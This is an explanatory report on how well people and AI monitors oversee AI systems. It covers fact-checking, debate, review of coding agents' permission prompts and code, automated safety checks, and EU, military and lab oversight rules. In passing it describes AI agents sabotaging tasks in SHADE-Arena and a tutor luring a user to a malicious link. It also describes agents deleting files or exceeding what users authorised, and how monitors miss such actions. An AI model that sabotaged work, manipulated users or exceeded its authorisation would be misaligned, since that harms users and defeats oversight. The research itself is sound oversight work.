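Like the selective automation in the fact-checking experiment, Xu and colleagues' combination used the model's confidence to decide which questions people should answer. One way to measure how well this works is to check how often the model was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect signal would score 100 percent, and a coin toss 50 percent.

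The best signal scored about 80 percent on a mixture of questions, but every signal scored about 50 percent on the transcripts of AI assistants. Recalibrating the model's confidence couldn't help, because it was about as high when the model was wrong as when it was right.

This is a serious weakness because judging transcripts is the task most like supervising an AI system, and it is also where people noticed different problems from the model. In one set of transcripts, raters noticed an assistant coaxing a user into finding a researcher's email address, while the model detected suspicious links. In another, raters recognised behaviour that resembled everyday fraud, while the model detected departures from instructions, such as the wrong amount of money going to an account.

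The raters' scores on transcripts may understate how well they judged. SHADE-Arena, one of the three sets, tests whether an AI agent can carry out sabotage while doing an ordinary job. Xu and colleagues labelled a transcript deceptive only if the sabotage succeeded, so a rater who spotted a failed attempt could be marked wrong. Raters agreed with the labels only 42 percent of the time, but they may have been right in some of the cases where they disagreed.

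Breaking questions into subtasks created another way to miss an error. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini divided the problem into ten subtasks about weeds, groundcover and keeping cats away, and included none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. The method got all 17 low-confidence transcripts wrong, and a rater's correct answers to the gardening questions would not have changed that result.

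Subtasks did help with questions that required several facts. On 20 such questions, the method scored 55 percent, compared with 45 percent for unassisted raters and 30 percent for the model.

A more informative confidence signal can help people even if the AI gets no more accurate. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AI advisers that were each right 66 percent of the time. People were more likely to outperform both the AI and their own unaided judgment when the AI's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

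### Attention and ability

The catch-rate formula for selective automation had two parts, and separating ability from attention gives it a third:

catch rate = share of errors that reach a reviewer × share of those the reviewer is able to recognise × share of those the reviewer actually catches

Suppose half of a system's errors reach a reviewer. The reviewer has the knowledge and time to recognise 40 percent of those, and catches 80 percent of the ones they could recognise. The reviewer therefore catches 16 percent of all the system's errors. Perfect attention would raise that only to 20 percent, while doubling the share the reviewer can recognise would raise it to 32 percent.

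Automation bias and complacency lower the last part. Bonuses and planted errors also mainly affect that part, so they can do little to help a rater who doesn't know enough chemistry to see that an answer is wrong.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected data that help separate ability from deference. They gave 416 raters 3,957 questions on tasks such as detecting deception and deciding whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. Some raters worked alone, some saw three possible answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 in random order, and others worked through subtasks prepared by Gemini 3 Flash.

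On the questions that Sonnet got wrong, the raters' majority vote was right 36.7 percent of the time when they worked unassisted and 20.6 percent when they saw Sonnet's suggestions. So of every 100 errors by Sonnet, unassisted raters would have missed about 63, and assisted raters missed about 16 more. On these figures, lack of ability accounted for roughly four times as many misses as the assistance did.

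Gemini's subtasks had a similar effect. Raters' accuracy on questions that Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2 to 21.8 percent, while their accuracy on all questions rose from 62.5 to 64.5 percent. An employer who tracked only overall accuracy would think the assistance had helped and would miss the two-fifths drop in accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong.

These comparisons are weaker evidence than a randomised experiment would provide. Shi and colleagues collected data for the three conditions in separate studies and couldn't establish that they had assigned people at random. The assistants also had no web search, even on factual questions where the versions of the models used for comparison could search. Some raters therefore saw worse advice than one would expect from the models' scores.

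Still, other details fit the idea that the suggestions misled people. On the deception questions, Sonnet's preferred answer was sometimes wrong while another answer on its list was right. Raters who chose from the list in those cases picked the right answer only 11 percent of the time, even though nothing on the screen showed which one Sonnet preferred. They may have chosen the wrong answer for the same reasons Sonnet did, so a list of alternatives wasn't enough to help them recognise the error.

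Shi and colleagues also found a reason to keep people involved when they are less accurate than the AI. Sonnet and Gemini tended to share more mistakes with each other than either did with people. Choosing perfectly between the two models' answers would have scored 74.9 percent, while choosing perfectly between one model's answers and the raters' would have scored 78 or 79 percent. But nobody had a way to choose perfectly. Shi and colleagues tried 260 setups for deciding when to use the human answer, and on average even the best rule in each setup did slightly worse than always using the more accurate source.

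### Evidence without a verdict

Google DeepMind researchers had more success with a narrower task. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked raters whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. (Rishub Jain co-led this study and led the two later ones, so the three are not fully independent.) An AI fact-checker searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its confidence was the share of those judgments that agreed, and this matched its accuracy fairly well.

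The AI fact-checker was right 87.7 percent of the time, and the raters' majority vote was right 80.6 percent of the time. When the raters decided the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident and the fact-checker decided the rest, accuracy rose to 89.3 percent, higher than either achieved alone. The combination did better because the raters were right on 71.3 percent of those 280 sentences, compared with 60.5 percent for the fact-checker.

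It worked better than in Xu and colleagues' experiment because people had an advantage in the cases where the AI's confidence was low. Even so, only about 111 of the fact-checker's roughly 236 errors were among the 280 sentences, so raters never saw the other 125 or so.

Jain and colleagues then tried nine ways of helping individual raters with the uncertain sentences. Only showing them search results and selected quotations, without the AI fact-checker's reasoning or verdict, significantly improved their accuracy, from 69.3 to 73.3 percent. Where the fact-checker was right, accuracy rose from 71.3 to 79.3 percent. Where it was wrong, the change from 61.5 to 64.0 percent was not significant.

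The evidence therefore had no clear effect, helpful or harmful, where the AI was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85 percent where the AI was right but significantly reduced it where the AI was wrong. Written reasons discouraged useful overrides among the innovation screeners too.

In a larger follow-up, raters saw the search results and quotations, and the raters and fact-checker together reached 91.3 percent accuracy. This left 87 uncaught errors per 1,000 sentences, compared with 123 for the fact-checker alone. Some of the improvement over 89.3 percent may have come from practice rather than the evidence, because the follow-up used a pool of raters who had become more experienced by then.

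A third round of experiments supports that doubt. Individual unassisted raters had improved from 75.1 to 82.7 percent, and combining their majority votes with the AI gave 90.3 percent. The search results and quotations no longer helped, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made raters worse. The unassisted raters' improvement is encouraging because it suggests that practice can make reviewers better, at least on a task where they can look things up.

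### Asking AI systems to argue or criticise

Debate is a proposed form of scalable oversight in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Its supporters hope that a false claim will be harder to defend when an opponent can point out its flaws.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in five experiments with 507 people. The topics were scientific and technical developments that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic passenger flight. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each made three short arguments, and then chose again.

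Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. In a comparison condition, a single AI adviser argued for one assigned answer, which could be right or wrong, and answered the participant's questions. Accuracy in that condition fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change small enough to be due to chance. Combining several people's choices after a debate, with more weight on the more confident people, gave the highest accuracy, 65.3 percent.

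One side of each debate was wrong, so the gain means that people became better at rejecting a false AI argument. But the researchers chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic, and the debate group started below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Part of the gain could have come from debates that only made people doubt their false beliefs and left them guessing.

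An earlier experiment on claims about COVID-19, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), found a smaller improvement from a higher starting point. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, while accuracy with a single adviser fell slightly, from 61.4 to 60.0 percent. Debate also led to fewer harmful changes of mind.

Jain and colleagues tested nine forms of help, including a simpler debate that showed raters two complete AI arguments for opposite verdicts. It didn't help when the fact-checker was right or hurt when it was wrong, and the raters may have ignored it. The studies differ in their tasks, models and participants, so comparing them can't show whether the extra rounds of argument explain the different results.

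All these debates also guaranteed that one AI would argue for the correct answer. Real questions often don't come with two candidate answers. If both copies of a model have the same blind spot, neither may think of the right answer, and a person could watch them debate two wrong ones.

AI critics, which look for faults in an output, have had mixed results. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) had people evaluate a model's answers and its criticisms of its own work, on exam questions where the AI outperformed them. In the reported comparisons, people were about 1.6 to 7 points more accurate than the AI had been at the previous stage. These gains are in overall accuracy, which Shi and colleagues' results show can rise while people correct fewer of the AI's errors. Shi and colleagues also say that an earlier critic, CriticGPT, improved individual people's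 performance, but that people working with it did no better than the model alone.

### When the AI is better than its reviewers

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed more than 100 experiments, and its results suggest that Xu and colleagues' small gain was not unusually bad. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of them was better alone. Combining them tended to improve accuracy where people outperformed the AI and reduce it where the AI outperformed people.

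An update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), found that human-AI combinations beat people working alone by about half a standard deviation. But in the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, the combinations fell about a third of a standard deviation short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Results varied widely between tasks. The averages count every mistake equally, so they don't rule out that human review catches a few disastrous errors while adding some minor ones.

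Xu and colleagues' exact percentages are a poor guide to how well specialists would supervise the best current systems. GPT-5-mini is far weaker than the strongest models of late 2026. A chemist would spot chemistry errors that the raters could not, but a stronger model may still make errors that specialists miss. None of these experiments had experts check a leading model's answers in their own field.

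Experts may also have better ways to check an answer than reading it. Programmers, for instance, can run AI-written code to see whether it works.

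## Software developers approving the work of coding agents

Running a program exposes some errors quickly, but a program can pass every test and still do the wrong thing. How often developers notice such errors matters more each year, because software development is currently the largest setting in which people approve the actions of capable AI agents. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions agents took through the company's public API. Anthropic says that people who use its coding agent, Claude Code, now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

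A coding agent is a language model that can edit files and run commands on a computer. People usually check its work at two points. A permission prompt appears before an action, such as deleting a folder, and the user allows or refuses it. Later, in code review, someone reads the finished changes, bundled into a "pull request", before the team merges them into its shared code. The reviewer has more to examine, but only the prompt can stop an irreversible command.

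### What a 97 percent approval rate shows

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93 percent and attributed this to "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve.

A high approval rate doesn't show automation bias, because most requests may be sound. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 5 are dangerous and 25 are harmless but not what the user wanted. A perfect reviewer refuses those 30 and approves 97 percent. A reviewer who approves all 30 and refuses 30 sound requests instead has the same approval rate.

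The same users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work, so they are willing to refuse it. This doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully than permission prompts. People can reject a good plan because they prefer another approach, and preference matters less in decisions such as whether to let Claude list the files in a folder.

Approval prompts also give developers little information for judging a command. *Let the Agent Do It* (2026) points out that a developer has to work out both what a command will do and whether it fits the task. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

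That example comes from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of these incidents. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for the user to make a decision (some reports involved both). Like accident inquiries, these reports leave out cases where a prompt prevented the damage.

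Many people get rid of the prompts. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a small study of a different permission system, reports that 13 of 16 participants said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss the prompts, and only three said they read them carefully. Anthropic reports that by June 2026 about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule letting some commands run without a prompt, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

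### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic needed known errors to measure how often people catch them, so it planted some, much as airports plant images of weapons. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured.

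The developers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6 percent of the time. The rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

That drop looks like fatigue, though some of it may come from differences between testers, since people who approve everything quickly get through more prompts. But fatigue within the session can't be the main problem, because about 83 percent of testers approved the command even early on. They may have already been in the habit of approving prompts, failed to understand the command, or not cared what happened to a test machine.

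Developers working on their own projects have more to lose and know their files better, so they might do better than the testers, but they have also clicked through far more prompts. Anthropic had a commercial reason to welcome the result, since the company reports that business customers who replaced prompts with an automated check completed about 25 percent more pull requests. In August 2026 it made that check the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans.

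### Approving less, interrupting more

Before that change, people had been giving up individual approvals on their own as they gained experience. In Anthropic's autonomy study, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with no manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from when it starts until it stops.)

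Anthropic interprets this as a change in the form of oversight. Someone who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing, and so rarely needs to interrupt it, while someone who lets it run has to step in when something looks wrong. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found in interviews with 17 experienced developers that, besides approving or reviewing work, they set limits in advance, plan the work with the agent and watch it as it runs.

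But many interruptions have nothing to do with catching errors. Claude itself classified a large sample of interruptions, and in 32 percent the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 percent the user already had enough help to carry on alone. If these shares are the same for experienced and new users, experienced users supply context or a correction in about 3 percent of turns and new users in a little under 2 percent.

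Interrupting an agent also works only for mistakes that take time. A developer can halt an agent that is slowly rewriting the wrong part of a program, but probably not one that deletes a database in a second. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 percent of the actions taken through its public interface were irreversible. At that rate, about eight of every 1,000 actions would be irreversible, and a person could reasonably examine those eight closely if the software could identify them.

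Another weakness of the comparison is that it covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Those who had reached 750 sessions by early 2026 were using Claude Code several times a day, and they may have been more skilled or more trusting from the start.

The usage data fit both interpretations. Some experienced users are probably watching for the mistakes that matter, while others have probably stopped checking the agent's work. Stopping may be reasonable for some tasks. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

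### Defects that pass the tests

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured what people miss when they look at an agent's finished code. They gave each of 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed the built-in checks, and in two it passed the checks but contained a defect. They told participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

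One silent defect was in a program that added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the defect, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results, a catch rate of 39 percent. Their records show where the other attempts broke down:

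| What participants did | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Relied on the built-in checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

The participants did some extra checking in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 34 of the 43 failures they never produced any evidence of the defect. An employer who required reviewers to run a test before approving, and logged that they had done so, would have recorded most of these failures as proper reviews. The participants wouldn't have warned the employer either, because in 79 percent of the failures they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

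Programming skill seems to have helped. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they didn't, but some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

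A visible failure may have made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visibly failed task, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive. If the effect is real, an employer would have to plant errors very often to keep reviewers careful.

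Feedback had a more encouraging result. Participants saw how their first three solutions had done before they started the other three, and their catch rate rose from 28 to 51 percent. They checked no more often in the second half, but their checks were more likely to reveal the defect and they interpreted the results better. Some of the gain may have come from practice with the tasks.

Participants fixed 8 percent of the silent defects in one task and 75 percent in another, so none of these percentages is a general catch rate for code review. Two-thirds of the agent's first attempts were wrong, far more than a developer would expect from a good agent. People usually miss more errors when errors are rare, so reviewers of a good agent might miss a larger share. But professional reviewers might catch more than the participants did, since they may know the project well and have colleagues and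 better tests to help them.

### More code and the same number of reviewers

Professional reviewers also have more and more code to read. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found AI assistants sped up individual coding tasks by more than 50 percent, and other research that found AI-generated contributions needed more rounds of review than human-written ones. If a team produces 50 percent more changes and its reviewers work the same hours, they have a third less time for each change, even without extra rounds.

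Developers cope partly by relying on tests, and some of those interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. This saves a lot of reading, but it would have missed every silent defect in the Python experiment.

Organisations depend on people to check agents in many other fields too. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents and analysed 86 systems in production or pilot use. Of these systems, 74 percent relied mainly on human evaluation, and 68 percent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. The 74 percent figure describes how teams judge whether an agent works well, so it doesn't mean a person approves each output. The survey also dates from 2025 and drew heavily on the researchers' professional networks.

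In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) use those figures to argue that reviewers' workload and the evidence available to them limit oversight. They also cite a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's. A buyer who compared only accuracy would not have known that one system required about a third more review.

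Their own study, published in November 2026, suggests that the record of a failed run often contains evidence of the mistake. They had Claude read the full records of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 68 of them, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only seven. The original mistake typically came about a fifth of the way through the run, so a person who looked only at the final output would have been looking at something produced long after it.

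It is less clear whether a person would have found that evidence. Claude judged that human review could have caught the mistake in 31 of the 95 runs, and that an independent judge reading the evidence the agents had ignored could have caught it in 70. Nobody reran the tasks with either safeguard, and the study didn't examine successful runs, whose records may also contain plenty of contradictory evidence.

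### AI reviewers and the tools they trust

People get bored reading long records, but software can read every line, so AI reviewers are an obvious substitute. Claude Code's automated check, for example, uses a language model to examine each potentially risky action and block it if it looks dangerous or goes beyond what the user authorised. The model doesn't see the agent's explanations, partly because it performed worse in Anthropic's tests when it could read them along with the results of the agent's actions.

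This check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers, or 89 percent. Adding the testers would have raised that to only 89.6 percent, because they refused just 6 of the 116 commands that the check allowed. If their refusals had been unrelated to the check's blocks, they would have refused about 16. The commands that the software missed were apparently harder for people too.

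The check did less well on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted, missing 17 percent of them. Some of the 52 were in the test set because an employee had refused the action. Anthropic said the check was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The paid testers are a fair stand-in for users who click through prompts, but not for careful reviewers.

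In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. AI code reviewers can fail in a similar way. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need* (2026) tested Claude models on code changes that looked right but were wrong. At one setting, Claude Haiku accepted 28 of these changes, even though its reviews named the defect in 16 of them. It may have classified the behaviour in question as something the task didn't require. A developer who read only the verdicts would have merged those 16 changes without learning of the defects named in the reviews.

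AI reviewers often consult other software, and they can trust it too much. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, October 2026) tested this with static analysers, which look for faults in code without running it. The researchers took functions with known security flaws, along with the repaired versions, and asked language models to judge whether each was safe. In most audits, the model also received notes from an analyser, some of which the researchers had falsified. A false assurance described a flawed function as containing a safety check that it lacked, and a false alarm described a repaired function as lacking a check that it contained.

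One DeepSeek model recognised 75 percent of the flawed functions with true notes and 64 percent with false assurances about the same operations. False alarms raised its accuracy on repaired functions from 67 to 79 percent, because the model searched for the supposedly missing check and found it. False assurances significantly reduced the detection of flaws in five of 11 model configurations, by 11 to 19 percentage points, while false alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the 11.

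Foroughi's participants likewise noticed false alarms more often than misses. It is harder to prove that a check is absent than to find one that exists, but this doesn't seem to be the main reason for the models' behaviour. During ordinary audits, the DeepSeek model disputed false assurances in only 28 percent of its answers, compared with 80 percent for false alarms. When Liu and Gao told it to verify each claim separately, it refuted 76 percent of the false assurances and 79 percent of the false alarms.

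Telling the models to be sceptical didn't reliably help. One such instruction raised accuracy under false assurances by 18 points at first, but the gain shrank to 8 points on new functions and could have been due to chance. Having the model check the analyser's claims in a separate step before judging the code worked better. In a test on 300 new pairs of functions, this raised the DeepSeek model's detection of flaws under false assurances from 54 to 66 percent, but it took twice as many calls to the model. A second model gained only 6 points, which was not statistically significant.

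## What laws and laboratory plans ask of human reviewers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to enable the people overseeing those systems to "remain aware" of automation bias. The Act appears to be the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. It relies partly on advising people to be sceptical, but similar advice did not reliably make a language model a better code reviewer.

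High-risk systems include AI used in hiring, education, credit and asylum, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission has estimated that 5 to 15 percent of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

These rules do not apply yet. Amendments moved the start date for the sensitive areas from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The rules will apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover a European army's use of a system like Lavender.

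### Article 14, clause by clause

The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider must also enable overseers to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

The first is to understand what the system can and can't do, and to monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions. This suits obvious failures. If a benefits system starts rejecting every applicant from one town, a caseworker may well notice. A plausible but wrong assessment of one applicant is much harder to spot, and knowing that the system sometimes makes such mistakes doesn't tell the caseworker which assessment is wrong.

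The second is to stay aware of automation bias. The clause does not require the provider to reduce it. In Skitka's simulations, an explicit warning reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission, so awareness may help reviewers avoid following bad recommendations but do little to help them notice problems the system fails to flag.

Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly, using whatever tools are available. Those tools could include a link to the evidence behind a claim, which helps people check the claim, or a fluent explanation, which may only persuade them.

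The fourth clause gives overseers the power to disregard, override or reverse an output, or to decide not to use the system. This power matters most to a person who already knows that something is wrong, and the advisers to England's exams regulator lacked it in 2020.

Finally, overseers must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. This works when harm builds up slowly and stopping is safe. Stopping an AI-controlled ventilator would be safe only if something else kept the patient breathing.

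Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Two reviewers who can't see each other's answers might do better than Skitka's pairs, who watched the same screen and made almost as many errors as people working alone. However, the requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, and those are some of the most likely uses of such systems.

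The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the system's logs for at least six months.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* points out that only the provider has an explicit duty concerning automation bias, while the deployer controls many of its causes, including workload and training. For example, a provider could put a clear warning on every screen, and the deployer could still give caseworkers only 90 seconds per claim. The paper argues that Article 26 should be read as requiring deployers to address automation bias too, as far as they control its causes, although Article 26 doesn't state that duty.

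### How anyone would prove a breach

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* argues that the awareness clause requires more than notifying people, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and a warning that changes nobody's behaviour doesn't make it effective. Providers may still treat the clause as only a duty to notify.

Even on the stricter reading, a regulator would struggle to prove a breach. One bad approval could be an ordinary mistake, so showing bias usually requires evidence from many decisions. Re-creating the work as an experiment would be slow and expensive. According to the article, courts will probably rely instead on psychologists who examine the working conditions and records, including the times of decisions. If a log showed 200 approvals at four seconds each, an expert could reasonably conclude that nobody had read the files. Two minutes per approval would prove much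 less, because the log wouldn't show what the person was looking at.

For some decisions, people don't agree on what counts as an error. The article adapts an example from Langer and colleagues in which a provider says its hiring system will select every group at no less than 80 percent of the rate of the most successful group. The system invites four of ten men and three of ten women to interview. The women's rate is 75 percent of the men's, so the list fails the provider's test, though it would have passed with one more woman. An overseer might still judge the list fair after looking at the candidates, and EU discrimination law might not use the provider's threshold. Unless people agree on which lists are wrong, nobody can calculate the share of errors that overseers catch.

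Draft Commission guidelines from May 2026 say that human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. But the Act has an exception for systems that pose no significant risk, and providers decide for themselves whether their systems qualify. A system can qualify if it isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. If the reviewers defer to the system anyway, the exception removes the Article 14 protections from people who need them.

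More detailed requirements may come from a European technical standard, since companies that follow an official standard under the Act can presume that they comply with the provisions it covers. The draft on human oversight, published in Germany by the standards body DIN as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has clauses called "Awareness of automation bias" and "Testing for automation bias". The second could be important because it goes beyond the words of the Act, but the two clauses together take up less than a page, which leaves little room for a detailed test. DIN took public comments on the draft until 7 October 2026.

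*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to methods that take considerable resources. A checklist can confirm that a caseworker attended a course and has an override button, but finding out whether the caseworker catches errors requires giving them cases that contain errors. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* suggests that testing each oversight arrangement in this way could be the gold standard, but expects lawmakers and standards bodies to be reluctant to require it everywhere.

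### Military and intelligence rules

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Its 2023 version, the latest before 2026, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive binds the department, but it is internal policy, so the government can change it without a vote in Congress.

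The directive allows weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human input, so "appropriate levels" does not require a person to approve every shot. It also covers weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected, and others that an operator can stop. Just Security warns that people routinely confuse these categories. The operator's job is very different in each, as it is in Patriot's two engagement modes.

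The directive also requires commanders and operators to use appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 fired within its rules of engagement, so this requirement would not necessarily have saved the aircraft. The directive's requirements for realistic testing and for training in a system's limitations address more of what went wrong.

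These requirements may soon change. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the whole chain of software from detecting a target to attacking it as itself a weapon system, which would require a new definition. That could bring more attention to systems like Maven, which recommend targets for people to attack with conventional missiles. With those systems, the weapon may do exactly what its operator intended even though the recommendation the operator accepted was wrong.

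Two international texts mention automation bias by name, and Kahn and colleagues quote both. Provision G of the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (2023) says states should train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its capabilities and limitations and reduce the risk of automation bias. Training those who approve its use is sensible because a commander who misunderstands a system's error rate can do more damage than any single analyst. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the declaration by October 2024, but it is not legally binding.

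The other text comes from UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons. A provisional version from May 2025 tells states to take measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". Detection is more demanding than training, because an army would have to compare what its operators accept with what they should have accepted. But "or" lets a state choose mitigation instead, and "as much as possible" sets no minimum.

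US intelligence agencies have rules on who manages AI and principles for its use. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Intelligence Community Directive 505* (ICD 505), signed in January 2025, makes each agency's chief AI officer responsible for overseeing its AI work. It also sets up a council where these officers share oversight methods and best practices.

ODNI's *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community* calls for "tempering technological guidance with the application of human judgment", especially when an action could deprive people of constitutional rights. An analyst with a summary of 400 messages could accept this principle and still not know how many to open. Intelligence agencies also have a standard for citing open sources, including AI-powered services, according to Federal News Network, but citations don't show what a summary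 leaves out.

### What AI companies ask people to check

Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated frameworks in 2025 describing how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Most such efforts are voluntary, and there is little evidence about how well they work in the long term. The companies use human judgment in several places, and the reviewers' jobs differ so much that a single figure for the share of problems they catch would mean little.

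Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on a model's dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them before the model is released. The group then makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide.

These reviewers see a few long reports, so they are unlikely to approve them out of habit, as people do with permission prompts. But their record can't show how good they are at catching errors. If they reviewed ten models a year and one report in ten understated a danger, they would have about one chance a year to catch such an error. If they missed it, they might not find out until someone misused the model. They also depend on the tests behind the reports, because even a careful reader would find nothing wrong with a report if the tests had missed a capability.

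Google DeepMind's April 2025 plan for the safety of very capable AI uses human judgment during training, partly through "amplified oversight", a form of scalable oversight. Amplified oversight aims to let people judge an output about as well as they would if they understood all the system's reasons for producing it. The plan also includes monitoring and access controls in case training fails.

When a reviewer approves a bad answer during training, the model may learn to give more answers like it, so errors missed in one round of review can raise the error rate that later reviewers face. A missed mistake in an intelligence summary, by contrast, lets through only one bad summary. The company's fact-checking experiments had correct answers to compare with, which would not be available for a question that nobody can yet answer.

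The clearest measurement comes from Anthropic's test of permission prompts, in which paid testers refused only 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands. That result supports the company's switch to an automated check more strongly than its advice that people review high-stakes changes themselves. It provides little evidence of how many errors an engineer would catch when carefully reviewing one important change.

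### Ben Green's objection, and two replies

In 2022 the policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms, and argued that they were worse than useless in some cases. People often can't do what these policies ask. They miss the algorithm's errors, and when they override it, they often make the decision worse. Yet an agency can point to the human reviewer to justify using an algorithm it could not otherwise defend. If the algorithm then harms someone, the agency and the algorithm's vendor can blame the employee who approved the decision.

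In Michigan, 44 percent of the fraud findings that involved a human reviewer were wrong, so an agency that said "a person reviews these cases" would have badly misled the public.

Green's argument requires only that agencies adopt systems they would otherwise reject and that reviewers fail to prevent enough of the resulting harm, so it can hold even if some reviewers are useful. If an agency would have used the same algorithm without a reviewer, even a poor reviewer could be an improvement. Catch rates alone can't show whether the argument holds, because that also depends on what the agency would have done without a reviewer to cite as a safeguard.

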